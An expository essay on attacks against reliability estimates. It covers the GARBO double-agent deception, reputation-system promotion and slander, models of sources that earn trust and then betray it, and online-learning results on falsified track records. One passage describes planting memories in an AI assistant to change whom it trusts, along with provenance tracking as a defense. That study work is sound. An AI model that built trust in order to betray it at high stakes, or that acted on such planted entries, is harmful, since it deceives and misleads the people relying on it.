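# How adversaries manipulate an agent's estimates of which sources are reliable

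## What a reliability estimate is and where it can be attacked

An agent that learns from others has to judge how far to believe each of them. The agent may be a person, a military staff or a computer program, and the judgment may be a careful calculation or a half-conscious habit. An adversary can mislead the agent by feeding it a falsehood, or by manipulating the judgment itself so that the agent comes to trust unreliable sources or distrust reliable ones. Computer scientists have studied attacks on this judgment mainly in online reputation systems, such as the user ratings on eBay. Philosophers and psychologists have studied the learning that these attacks exploit.

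The German High Command had to make a judgment of this kind in June 1944. Allied troops had landed in Normandy on the 6th. On the 9th Juan Pujol, a British double agent codenamed GARBO who the Germans believed ran a network of spies in Britain, reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main assault would come further north, at the Pas de Calais. Erwin Rommel proposed moving divisions from there to Normandy. The commander-in-chief, Gerd von Rundstedt, believed Pujol's story and overruled Rommel, and through July and August two armoured and 19 infantry divisions waited for an invasion that never came. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, Pujol and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents and wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. By 1944 the Germans trusted the network completely.

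### Reliability and weight

A source is anything whose reports an agent uses, such as a person, a website, a sensor, a dataset, a software tool or another agent. Its reliability is the probability that a report from it is true. The agent never sees this probability and has only a reliability estimate, or trust, which may be wrong. The weight of a report is how far it moves the agent's belief or decision. Pujol's reliability on the question that mattered was close to zero, but the Germans estimated it to be high, and his message carried enough weight to help hold 21 divisions in place.

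For a question with two possible answers, the weight has an exact form. Suppose that a source is right with probability r, whichever answer is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then multiplies the agent's odds on the reported answer by r/(1−r). On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, and the weight of the report is

ln(r / (1 − r)).

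The agent adds up the weights of the reports for one answer, subtracts the weights of those for the other, and chooses an answer by the sign of the result. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule makes fewer errors on average, provided that the sources err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the agent knows each r. In practice the agent uses its estimate of each r instead.

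| Estimated r | Weight of a report | Belief in the reported answer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.20 | 90% |
| 0.6 | +0.41 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 10% |

One source at 0.9 outweighs five independent sources at 0.6 that all disagree with it, but not six. A change in the estimate also affects a report's weight more when the estimate is near 0 or 1. Raising an estimate from 0.5 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the weight, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40.

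The last row of the table describes an anti-reliable source, one that is wrong more often than right, so its reports are evidence for the opposite of what they claim. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with imaginary news stations whose experts endorsed the better of two policies with probability 0.75 (a helpful station), 0.5 (a random one) or 0.25 (an opposite one). The opposite station is in principle as informative as the helpful one, and the best response is to choose the policy its experts don't endorse. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same point about an expert who is consistently wrong. Inverting a source's reports requires a question with two possible answers, because ruling out one answer of ten still leaves nine.

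Inverting a source's reports is dangerous when the reliability estimate is wrong. If a source is right nine times in ten but the agent estimates its reliability at 0.1, the agent would do better to ignore the source, because each true report pushes the agent's belief away from the truth as strongly as it should have pushed it towards the truth.

### Learning with and without outcomes

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares strategies for estimating r, two of which matter here. One is outcome-based learning, which checks reports against what later turns out to be true. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024), by the same three researchers, illustrates it with a pregnancy test. The maker tries the test on many women, waits, and counts how often it came out positive among those who turned out to be pregnant and among those who did not.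 Such counts make up a track record, the record of a source's past reports and how they turned out.

Berend and Kontorovich give the formula that turns a record into a weight. If a source has been right k times out of m, the weight is

ln((α + k) / (β + m − k)),

where α and β stand for what the agent assumed before it had seen anything. An agent that starts out thinking every reliability equally likely sets both to 1. A source without a record then has a weight of zero, and as the record grows the weight approaches the one that the true reliability would give.

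Often an agent never finds out whether a report was true. Nobody can rerun the Kennedy assassination to check whether Oswald did it, and a court hears a witness once, on one case. The court might still look for speech patterns or eye movements that have accompanied lying in other people, which is an indirect form of outcome-based learning. Even that may be impossible if the agent never meets the source. Hahn and colleagues see two remaining options. The agent can assume some fixed reliability, say 0.66, on the ground that people would hardly bother to talk to each other if they were not right more often than wrong. Or it can use belief-based learning, checking reports against what it already believes. Someone who hears that the Earth is flat becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it, and also trusts the speaker less. The strategy is intuitive enough that philosophers have defended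 it as rational, and Erik Olsson has modeled it formally. Its hazard is that an agent with a false belief loses trust in a source that correctly contradicts that belief.

The line between the two kinds of learning is not entirely sharp. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) object to their own distinction because outcome-based learning presupposes outcomes known with complete certainty, and nothing is known that well. Even a pregnancy is inferred from seeing a belly and later a baby. They keep the distinction on pragmatic grounds, which seems right. But the objection matters more when there is an adversary, because whoever controls what the agent accepts as an outcome also controls how it scores its sources.

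Engineered systems often use a stand-in for the outcome. *IPEK* (2026) describes a scheme in which vehicles in a radio network rate one another, and the scheme checks each rating against the consensus. A colluding attacker that keeps deviating loses half of its remaining credibility in every round that tests it, while an honest witness that deviates by 0.1 on average keeps at least 0.8. Both figures hold only while honest vehicles form the consensus. Once attackers are in the majority, they keep their credibility and honest vehicles lose theirs. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that several AI agents share, mixes both kinds of learning. It keeps a trust score for each agent, adds 0.015 when a recalled memory passes verification, subtracts 0.02 for a contradictory entry, and by default bars agents below 0.3 from writing or deleting. The system therefore also penalizes an agent that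 correctly contradicts a stored falsehood.

### Promotion and slander

Promotion is an attack that raises trust in an unreliable source, and slander is an attack that lowers trust in a reliable one. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) uses nearly the same two categories, but its "self-promoting" attackers only raise their own standing. An adversary can also promote someone else, as Pujol did with his sub-agents.

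The formula for a track record shows how much each attack changes a source's weight. A source with eight correct reports out of ten has a weight of ln(9/3), or 1.10, if α and β are 1. Ten forged successes raise the weight to 1.85, while ten forged failures lower it to −0.37, so the agent treats the source's reports as evidence against what they claim. A single forged success adds 0.11, and a single forged failure subtracts 0.29. Slander therefore needs fewer forged entries than promotion to shift the weight of a source with a good record by the same amount. For a source with a bad record, promotion needs fewer.

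A system's design can also make one of these attacks more effective than the other. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) reports experiments with self-promotion and slander on one reputation measure, in which slander had roughly ten times the effect. This was because users could rate others but not themselves, so the factor of ten is weak evidence about other systems. A system that counts only positive feedback is immune to slander, as Hoffman and colleagues note, but its honest users can't report a cheat. Making a system less sensitive to complaints protects honest users from a hostile group, but it also lets cheats continue for longer.

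### What an adversary can falsify

An agent estimates a source's reliability by consulting a record of the source's behaviour, or some substitute for that record, and stores the estimate in memory. An adversary can interfere with the source's behaviour, the record, the way the agent consults the record or its substitute, or the stored estimate.

Faking the source's conduct takes the most patience. In November 1942, one of Pujol's imaginary agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, which was true and pointed to the coming landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but the British had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans wrote back that they were sorry about the delay but that the reports were "magnificent". They were right to score the report as accurate, but their records could not show that the source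 had told the truth only when it was worthless to them.

A source's track record can be forged even when the source does nothing new. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the forms this takes in science: citation cartels, whose members inflate one another's reputation, and bad-mouthing, the unfair negative assessment of competitors. Requiring proof that each rating belongs to a real transaction helps against invented ratings, but it helps less against colluders who, as Hoffman and colleagues describe, carry out real transactions with each other to collect genuine praise.

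When a source's record is missing or too long to read, agents fall back on credibility cues such as a name, a credential, a citation, or apparent agreement. These cues are easy to read and often easy to fake. For example, SourceRank, a score for software packages, gives a package credit for linking to a source code repository. *SourceBroken* (2025) points out that an attacker can link a malicious package to someone else's legitimate repository and get the same credit.

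Finally, the adversary can overwrite the stored estimate directly, for instance by planting a memory in an AI assistant. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, distinguish changing what such an assistant believes from changing whom it trusts. They argue that the second is harder to detect, because outside logs can expose an invented fact but contain nothing to check a preference against. A partial remedy is to record the provenance of each entry, meaning the channel by which it arrived, independently of what the entry says. *SuperLocalMemory* does this alongside its trust scores.

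### One judgment or many

Because agents reuse their reliability estimates, a false estimate spoils every judgment for which the agent consults the source, whereas a false report spoils only the judgment it is used for. This reuse assumes that a source is equally likely to tell the truth on every item. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), most methods for extracting the truth from conflicting sources make the same assumption. It saves work and is reasonable for many sources, but it also allowed the trust Pujol had earned with his reports on troopships to carry over to his reports on the invasion of France.

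A false reliability estimate can add more error than a single lie within a few questions. Suppose an agent faces a series of two-answer questions, each at even odds and each with one report from the same source, and its error is the squared difference between its belief and the truth. If the agent trusts the source at 0.9, a false report leaves an error of 0.81 where a true one would have left 0.01, so a single lie adds 0.80. A false estimate adds error on every question, equal on average to the square of the difference between the estimate and the true reliability. If an adversary raises the estimate for a source that guesses at random to 0.9, this adds 0.16 per question, and the total exceeds 0.80 at the sixth question. Slander that lowers the estimate for an honest source from an accurate 0.9 to 0.5 adds the same amount per question. Slander that lowers it to 0.1 adds 0.64 per question,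 and the total exceeds 0.80 at the second.

Attacking trust is not always the more effective option. Hahn and colleagues note that an agent with plenty of independent evidence will reach the truth even if it badly misjudges the quality of that evidence, as long as it is right about which answer each report supports. Rating a 0.9 source at 0.6 only delays such an agent, whereas rating it at 0.4 leads the agent towards the wrong answer. Questions also differ in importance, so one false report at the right moment can outweigh hundreds of small errors. Pujol's handlers built up his reputation so that one such report would be believed.

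Outcomes may not correct a false reliability estimate either. Pujol arranged to send the Germans an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June, warning that the invasion force was about to leave, but their radio operator was not listening. When German intelligence realized what it had missed, it gave Pujol additional credit for reliability. On 29 July, more than seven weeks after the Allies landed in Normandy, it told him that he had won the Iron Cross. The questions are therefore whether and when a false reliability estimate does more damage than a false report, and why the error can persist despite the evidence against it.

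## Sources that earn trust in order to misuse it

Much of the Germans' trust in Pujol rested on true reports, such as his news of the convoy. The contributor who hid a backdoor in the XZ Utils compression software in 2024 had likewise done useful work on it for more than two years. An agent that trusts such a source applies outcome-based learning correctly, to records that nobody has tampered with. But the source has no fixed reliability for the agent to measure, because it decides each time whether to tell the truth. Economists have worked out when such a source should betray the agent, and computer scientists have worked out how much harm it can do to an agent that updates its trust by a known rule.

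### When it pays to cash in

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent who relies on an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who reports honestly, or an enemy, who gains when the agent goes wrong. The two interact repeatedly, on questions of differing importance, and the agent learns after each one whether the report was true. A lie exposes an enemy, since a friend would never lie. The enemy can therefore deceive the agent only once, and it benefits from acting like a friend until then. Sobel describes the eventual lie as the adviser cashing in on its reputation.

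Suppose an enemy answers two questions for an agent that thinks it is 90% likely to be a friend. The enemy wants to maximize the agent's squared error, weighted by each question's importance. The first question has an importance of 1. On the second, the enemy lies because it no longer needs its reputation. If it told the truth on the first question, the agent gives this lie a 90% probability, and the squared error is 0.81. If the agent caught it lying on the first question, the agent ignores the second answer and stays at 50%, and the squared error is 0.25. An intact reputation therefore adds 0.56 times the second question's importance to the weighted error.

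The enemy's potential gain from lying immediately depends on what the agent expects. An agent that expects both friends and enemies to tell the truth on the first question will believe the first report completely, so a lie produces an error of 1. The enemy does better to wait if the second question is more than about 1.8 times as important as the first. By a similar calculation, it lies immediately if the second question is less than about 1.07 times as important. Between those ratios, it does best to choose randomly between lying immediately and waiting.

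The example also shows why testing a new source on small matters can fail. If the stakes are far higher on the important question than on the test, every enemy will pass the test by telling the truth, and the agent should still put the chance that the source is a friend at 90%. A true report is evidence of good intentions only to the extent that an enemy might have lied instead. The Germans could have recognized that a British-controlled agent would also have sent them the news about the convoy. Raising the stakes in small steps works better, because it gives an impatient enemy a reason to lie, and so reveal itself, while the damage is still small.

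### Noise gives a liar cover

Real advisers make honest mistakes, which makes an enemy's lies harder to identify. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders whose own information is noisy and whose announcements move the price of an asset. The public sees whether an announcement came true, but not whether a wrong one was a lie or a bad forecast, so an insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

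In Sobel's model a single lie exposes a dishonest adviser, but exposure can take much longer when honest advisers also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest adviser is right 80% of the time, and that a dishonest one has equally good information but one time in four reports the opposite of what it believes. The dishonest adviser is then right 65% of the time. An agent that knows these figures and is 90% sure its adviser is honest should lower that to 84% after seeing one mistake, but three correct reports in a row bring it back above 90%. If the adviser is dishonest, it takes on average about 36 reports, nine of them reversed, before the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely.

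Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary when truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions remove the reason to lie without changing how the agent learns, which seems sensible when the agent learns this slowly.

Pei (2018), in *Trust and Betrayals*, found gradual exploitation in a setting where nobody is honest by nature. A patient seller wants the trust of a succession of buyers and always gains something by betraying them, but the buyers don't know how much. In the equilibria that are most profitable for the seller, it builds its reputation and exploits it little by little. An agent that watches only for a single dramatic betrayal would miss this.

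### When a source does better by keeping its word

Reputation can also restrain an opportunist. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies promises rather than reports of fact, partly because facts can be hard to verify afterwards. In its model, a firm meets customers one after another, announces what it will do, and then acts. Each customer sees the current announcement and a record of whether the firm kept its word each time before. An honest firm keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic firm promises and does whatever it likes. Even an honest firm sometimes fails to keep its word. Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, and in 1992 losses abroad wiped those profits out.

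A sufficiently patient opportunistic firm can provably secure almost the profit it would earn if it could commit in advance to its best course of action. The main conditions are that the firm usually knows which promises it will be able to keep, and that any of its possible actions may sometimes be unavailable.

In the simplest case, an honest firm can always deliver. Suppose customers think there is a 10% chance that the firm is honest and a 30% chance that it will break its word this time. If it keeps its word, the chance that it is honest rises to 0.1/0.7, or 14%. Customers can be this suspicious at most six times, because after six kept promises the chance that the firm is honest is 85%, which leaves at most a 15% chance of betrayal. From then on they believe its promises. Errors in the list slow this learning but don't overturn the result.

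How far an agent can rely on this result depends on the adversary. The theorem sets a minimum on what the opportunist can earn by keeping its word, but an opportunist that could earn more from a well-timed betrayal would still betray. The theorem also applies only to sources that care about a long future, whereas MI5 cared about one summer and was quite willing to sacrifice Pujol's reputation for it.

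Fudenberg and colleagues assume that customers see much less than the whole history, which helps the opportunist. They also constructed a case in which customers can see every past announcement and action, and there the opportunist gets a payoff of 1.75 instead of nearly 2. To look honest in that case, it has to make the same promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep them, and this reduces the reward for building a reputation.

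*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) presents another model, in which a seller can cheat and then erase the record of it at a low cost, so customers see only the good entries. Hiding bad outcomes matters less here than one might expect. A patient opportunist still builds up good entries, because repeated erasing leaves a cheat with a shorter record than an honest seller, and customers can take length as a sign of honesty. However, the opportunist still cheats some of the time, however long its record. The result also depends on customers knowing how long the record should be, which many agents don't.

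### Multiplicative weights

The agents in these models reason about what an enemy would do. Much software instead just gives less weight to sources that turn out to be wrong. One standard rule for this is multiplicative weights. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) describes it as widely used in collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations.

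Each source, or expert, has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In every round, each expert reports 0 or 1, and the agent's forecast is the weighted average of the reports. The agent then learns the answer, and its loss is the distance between the forecast and the answer. It multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a fixed penalty factor between 0 and 1, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. Suppose there are two experts with weights of 0.5 each, and the penalty factor is 0.5. If only one expert is wrong, its weight drops to 0.25, and rescaling then brings it to 1/3 and the other expert's weight to 2/3. If both are right or both are wrong, the weights don't change.

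Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, asked how much harm one malicious expert can do to such an agent. Its only companion is an honest expert who is right with probability m in every round. The malicious expert always knows the correct answer, as well as m and the current weights, and chooses when to lie so as to make the total loss as large as possible. The agent sees the correct answer after every round, which is about as favourable an assumption as it could ask for. If the malicious expert's weight is p, the possibilities are these:

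| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Agent's loss | Malicious expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies | right | p | falls |
| lies | wrong | 1 | unchanged |
| tells the truth | right | 0 | unchanged |
| tells the truth | wrong | 1 − p | rises |

An agent that listened only to the honest expert would lose 1 whenever that expert erred, or 1 − m per round on average. Relative to that baseline, a lie from the malicious expert adds p to the loss when the honest expert is right, and the truth subtracts p when the honest expert is wrong. The malicious expert can therefore regain weight only by reducing the agent's loss.

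### Lying at a high weight and recovering at a low one

Etesami and colleagues had already settled the case in which the malicious expert must decide before the first round when it will lie. In the long run, it can't push the average loss above 1 − m, and lying every round is close to its best strategy. With m at 0.8, a penalty factor of 0.5 and equal starting weights, the constant liar's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, dropping each time the honest expert is right. These fractions add up to about 1.26, which is the most extra loss the constant liar can cause, so over 1,000 rounds the agent loses about 201 instead of 200.

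A crude liar does nearly as much harm as a sophisticated one, but the harm is tiny in both cases. The researchers took the similarity as a sign that the rule is fragile, though the small amount of harm supports a more favorable reading. They also describe a schedule that does somewhat better than constant lying. At m = 0.8, it alternates one lie with four true reports for the first half of the game, then lies throughout the second half. The advantage per round still approaches zero as the game gets longer.

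A liar that can watch its own weight does better. Bayraktar and colleagues analysed a strategy with two steps: lie at the starting weight, and once a lie has reduced the weight, tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and the weight comes back. At the settings above, the malicious expert lies at 1/2 and recovers at 1/3. Each successful lie adds 1/2 to the agent's loss, and each recovery takes only 1/3 off it, so every full cycle leaves the agent worse off by 1/6. A cycle lasts 6.25 rounds on average, 1.25 of them spent lying and five spent waiting for the honest expert to err. The average loss is therefore 0.20 + (1/6)/6.25, or about 0.227 per round. In general, if a lie takes the weight from p to g, the strategy costs the agent

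1 − m + m(1 − m)(p − g)

per round.

Under this strategy, the malicious expert lies in 20% of rounds, so it is right 80% of the time, as often as the honest expert. If the agent replaced it with a second honest expert, the average loss would go back to 0.20. An agent that only counted hits and misses would rate the malicious and honest experts the same, because all of the harm comes from the timing of the lies.

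Bayraktar and colleagues also proved that no adaptive strategy can push the long-run loss above 1 − m², which is 0.36 here, but the true maximum at these settings is 0.227. The malicious expert's weight can only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on downwards, or 2/3, 4/5 and so on upwards. Neighbouring weights are at most 1/6 apart, so a cycle of lying and recovering can gain at most 1/6. Cycles also can't come faster than one every 6.25 rounds on average, because a lie lowers the malicious expert's weight only when the honest expert is right, and telling the truth restores it only when the honest expert is wrong. A loss of 0.36 would require a single lie to take the malicious expert from full weight to none.

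Punishing errors more severely backfires against this strategy because the rule penalizes lies and honest mistakes equally. With a penalty factor of 0.1, a lie cuts the malicious expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.09, but the honest expert's next mistake restores it to 0.5. The average loss rises to 0.265, compared with 0.204 under a mild factor of 0.9.

Bayraktar and colleagues therefore propose shrinking the penalty as the rounds go by. The agent multiplies the weight of an expert who errs in round t by e^(−η), where η = √(8 ln 2 / t). This factor is 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in the hundredth and 0.98 in the ten-thousandth. Eventually a lie hardly changes the liar's weight, so the weight at which it lies is almost the same as the weight at which it recovers. A standard theorem then guarantees that the agent's expected total loss over N rounds exceeds the honest expert's by at most about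 1.18√N. The average loss returns to 1 − m, or 0.20.

After 100 rounds, however, the guarantee only keeps the average below 0.32, and it takes about 2,000 rounds to improve on 0.227. It is therefore of little use to an agent that consults a source a few dozen times.

The malicious expert in this game is very well informed. Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious expert with no information about the answers can do no better than toss a coin in each round. They also simulated four equally accurate honest experts facing one malicious expert, and the loss was close to that with a single honest expert who held the four's combined weight. Adding honest sources therefore reduces the malicious expert's starting weight but otherwise changes the game little.

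A more serious limitation is that every round counts equally. In Sobel's model the enemy waits for an important question before lying, and neither version of multiplicative weights protects much against that. If m = 0.8 and the penalty factor is 0.5, the honest expert will typically err five times in 25 rounds. If a malicious expert tells the truth in all 25, its weight will rise from 0.5 to 0.97, and if the next question is the important one, its lie will decide the forecast. Shrinking penalties don't prevent this, because they are still large in the early rounds. The agent's average loss would still look very low, because the malicious expert corrected most of the honest expert's mistakes. If the agent never learned the answer to the important question, the malicious expert would also keep its weight.

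### Con-man agents

Designers of online marketplaces have proposed many formulas for calculating a trust score from past dealings. Salehi-Abari and White (2009), in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, tested three of them against a simulated "con-man", a program that behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once and repeats the cycle. Each simulation ran for 400 dealings, and the victim recognized each cheat immediately.

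All three formulas ended up trusting a con-man that was patient enough. One, by Yu and Singh, runs from −1 to 1. In the test, each good act closed 5% of the gap between a positive score and 1, and the setting for bad acts was ten times as large. Con-men with 20 or more good acts per cycle still came out as trustworthy. Under FIRE, a formula that gives recent dealings more weight, the con-man with 20 good acts per cycle never fell below 0.72. The third formula, Regret, gave these scores:

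| Good acts per act of cheating | Regret's trust score | Plain average, with good as +1 and cheating as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last column, which is simple arithmetic, complicates the finding. Regret's scores nearly match the con-man's true average conduct, so it is hard to say that the con-man deceived the formula. Salehi-Abari and White also mention an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones a month and keeps a rating above 90%. A buyer choosing at random from that seller's stock would get a good microphone 98% of the time.

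The damage comes from cheating when more is at stake. The simulations leave this out, but another of their examples includes it. Bob, who manages a flour mill, delivers 50 kg of good flour to Carol's bakery ten days in a row. Carol then doubles her order, and Bob sends 100 kg of bad flour. She goes back to 50 kg and the cycle repeats. Only one delivery in 11 is bad, but the bad deliveries make up one-sixth of the flour. Carol's estimate of Bob's reliability is accurate for the average delivery but wrong for the large ones, which are the only ones where she acts on her increased trust.

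The proposed repair is modeled on a second baker, Alice, who remembers bad deliveries. After each one she orders less than before and waits longer before raising the order, and after five cycles she cancels the contract. In the formula, each act of cheating reduces the credit for later good acts and increases the penalty for later bad ones. Good conduct gradually restores the credit but leaves the penalty unchanged. In the simulations, every con-man ended with a low score, and the scores of those with the shortest cycles fell fastest.

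Salehi-Abari and White's later paper, *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (2010), replaced the fixed cycle with a smarter con-man that cheats whenever its trust score reaches a chosen threshold. They proved that under the existing formulas, the number of good acts needed to recover from each betrayal never exceeds a fixed limit. A con-man who cheats at a trust of 0.9 needs nine good acts every time under a family of formulas based on the same kind of count as Berend and Kontorovich's, and 14 under Yu and Singh's formula with the settings above. Under the repaired formula, the number rises with every cycle.

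That last proof omits the rule by which good conduct restores the credit. Without that rule, a con-man that cheats at 0.9 needs about 43 good acts after the first betrayal, 178 after the second and 1,000 after the third. With the rule included, it needs about 23, 32 and 42 at the same settings. The number of good acts needed still rises, and later rises faster, but a patient con-man can betray several times with fairly little effort before the formula shuts it out.

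The repair also penalizes honest sources that sometimes fail. The score depends only on the sequence of good and bad outcomes, so a supplier who had an accident once every 21 deliveries would get the same score as the con-man with a 20-delivery cycle. After 400 dealings with that con-man, the credit for a good act had dropped from 0.05 to 0.00005, so the score could barely recover. Benabou and Laroque's insiders could hide among honest advisers because the public made allowance for mistakes, and this formula makes very little. It would also magnify the effect of any bad outcome that an adversary falsified, since each bad outcome increases the penalty for the next and slows recovery.

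## When a falsified track record costs more than a false report

An adversary can use click fraud and fake ratings to destroy trust in a source, or to build it faster than through years of good conduct, because they alter the record from which the agent computes trust. Forging a record also seems likely to do more harm than making a false report, because agents reuse their reliability estimates. If an agent consults a source a thousand times before correcting its estimate, one forgery might harm it each time.

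The argument that a falsified track record does more harm than a false report depends on how quickly the agent corrects its estimates. Suppose an agent learns the outcome of every decision and follows whichever of two sources has fewer recorded errors. One source is always right, but before the first decision an adversary adds 1,000 forged failures to its record. The agent then follows the other source until that source has made 1,000 errors. This takes 1,000 decisions if the other source is always wrong and about 5,000 if it is wrong one time in five, but the agent makes 1,000 errors either way. Each forged failure therefore causes one wrong decision, and a believed false report can do the same.

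Forging a record is therefore worse than lying only if the adversary can cause more than one error with each forged entry. Several results in online learning theory bear on when this is possible.

### One perfect source among many

In *Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (2025), Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu analysed an agent that chooses one of K sources to follow in each of many rounds. In each round, every source is either right, for a loss of 0, or wrong, for a loss of 1 (the theorems also allow values in between). One of the sources is perfect. The agent suffers the true loss of the source it followed but never observes that loss. It sees only a record of how every source did, and an adversary can falsify up to C entries for each source. An advertising system is in roughly this position when it can count clicks but can't tell which ones came from customers.

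The three researchers proved that the best possible rule has a worst-case loss on the order of C ln K. No rule can guarantee a loss below ½C(log₂ K − 1), and one rule guarantees a loss of at most (2C + 1) ln K + 2C.

Exponential weighting can do much worse. In this form of multiplicative weights, each recorded error multiplies a source's weight by e^(−η), and the agent follows each source with probability proportional to its weight. For any fixed η, if there are at least C sources, the adversary can make the agent lose on the order of ηC²/ln K. With 1,000 sources, η = 1 and an honest record, the same agent would lose at most about 11 in total, however long it ran.

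### Slander, then a series of decoys

For example, when K and C are both 1,000 and η is 1, the adversary starts by recording the perfect source as wrong in each of 1,000 rounds, even though every source is right. This reduces the source's weight to e^(−1000) times that of the others and uses up the adversary's allowance for that source.

The adversary now promotes a decoy. For about seven rounds, every source except the perfect one is wrong, and the adversary hides only the decoy's errors. Since ln 1,000 is 6.9, this cuts the weights of the other ordinary sources by a factor of 1,000. The decoy then has about as much weight as all of them together, and the agent follows it half the time. For the next 993 rounds, the decoy is wrong and every other source is right, but the adversary hides the decoy's errors, so the weights don't change and the agent loses about 500.

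By then the adversary has falsified 1,000 entries for the decoy and can no longer protect it. It lets seven of the decoy's errors through, which lowers the decoy's weight to match the other sources, and starts again with another source. Papagiannis and colleagues omit this step from their printed construction, but the bound in their theorem holds once it is added. Without it, used decoys keep their weight, each new decoy has to share the agent's trust with all the earlier ones, and the total loss is only about 5,600.

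Each cycle adds 6.9 recorded errors to every source but the perfect one. After 144 cycles, each of the others has nearly 1,000 recorded errors, the number the adversary forged for the perfect source at the start, and the perfect source is about to regain its influence. In general, when η is 1, there are about C/ln K decoys and each adds at least C/2 to the agent's loss, so the loss is C²/(2 ln K). For K = C = 1,000, the loss is about 72,000 over some 146,000 rounds in which the agent could have made no errors.

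The agent would see little wrong, because its choices have about 1,070 errors on the falsified record and the best-looking source has 995. Exponential weighting meets its standard guarantee of performing nearly as well as the best source on whatever record it receives.

### Dropping sources instead of weighting them

A cruder rule does better. The agent starts with all K sources, follows one of the remaining sources uniformly at random each round, and permanently drops any source whose recorded errors exceed C. It never drops the perfect source, because all of that source's recorded errors are forgeries and there are at most C of them. Any other source can make at most 2C + 1 true errors before the agent drops it, since the adversary can hide at most C of them and the agent drops the source at C + 1 recorded errors.

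While N sources remain, an error by one of them adds 1/N to the agent's loss on average. The first source the agent drops has therefore added at most (2C + 1)/K, the second at most (2C + 1)/(K − 1), and so on up to (2C + 1)/2 for the last. These losses sum to less than (2C + 1) ln K, and the sources the agent never drops add at most 2C in total.

Against the series of decoys, the elimination rule keeps all 1,000 sources to the end and follows the current decoy only one time in a thousand. It loses about 1,100, mostly in the short stretches when nearly every source is wrong. It resists the attack because it ignores any difference between two records that forgery could explain. Exponential weighting with η = 1, by contrast, treats a difference of seven errors as overwhelming.

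Another attack makes every rule lose on the order of C ln K. The adversary picks half of the sources at random and makes them wrong for C rounds, while recording all the sources as right. The agent can't tell the halves apart, so it loses at least C/2 on average. The adversary then reveals which half was bad and repeats the attack on the good half. With 1,000 sources and C = 1,000, it can do this nine times, for a loss of about 4,500.

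| | K = C = 1,000 | K = C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that an adversary can force on any rule | 4,500 | 61,000 |
| Most that the elimination rule can lose | 15,800 | 204,000 |
| Loss of exponential weighting to the decoys (η = 1) | 72,000 | 5.4 million |
| Entries falsified in the decoy attack | 145,000 | 10.9 million |

The elimination rule requires the agent to know C, which is a serious practical weakness. If the agent drops sources after 900 recorded errors and the adversary forges 1,000, the agent permanently drops the perfect source. The rule also requires a perfect source to exist, because a source that errs once in a hundred rounds will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

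*Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, a follow-up by Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), attributes the large loss to how severe the penalty is. If the agent sets η to 1/C, exponential weighting also keeps its loss to the order of C ln K. At C = 1,000, the forged failures then reduce the perfect source's weight to 37% of what it was, so the adversary can no longer make the agent disregard it. Severe penalties also backfired against the malicious expert that timed its lies, though for a different reason.

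Setting η to 1/C again requires knowing C. Sima and colleagues avoid this by starting the agent with a low guess. Whenever even the best record contains twice as many errors as the guess, the agent raises the guess and resets all the weights to be equal. This increases the loss by at most a factor of ln C. The reset restores the weight of a slandered source. It seems essential, because the researchers proved that an agent that only adjusts its penalties as it goes can lose on the order of C^β, for any β between 1 and 1.5. In their simulations, with between 16 and 4,096 sources, doubling the falsification roughly doubled the loss of the agent that reset its weights, while the loss of the agent that only adjusted its penalties grew by a factor of about 2.7.

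### Counting every falsified entry

The limit of 1,000 falsified entries applies to each source separately, and the adversary used it up on the perfect source and on each of 144 decoys. It falsified 145,000 entries in all to cause a loss of 72,000, so each entry caused about half an error, not the 72 errors you get by dividing the loss by the limit for one source. The ratio is the same in the larger example. The attack by halves is far less efficient, because the adversary has to hide 1,000 errors for almost every one of the 1,000 sources to cause a loss of 4,500, which is less than one error per hundred falsified entries.

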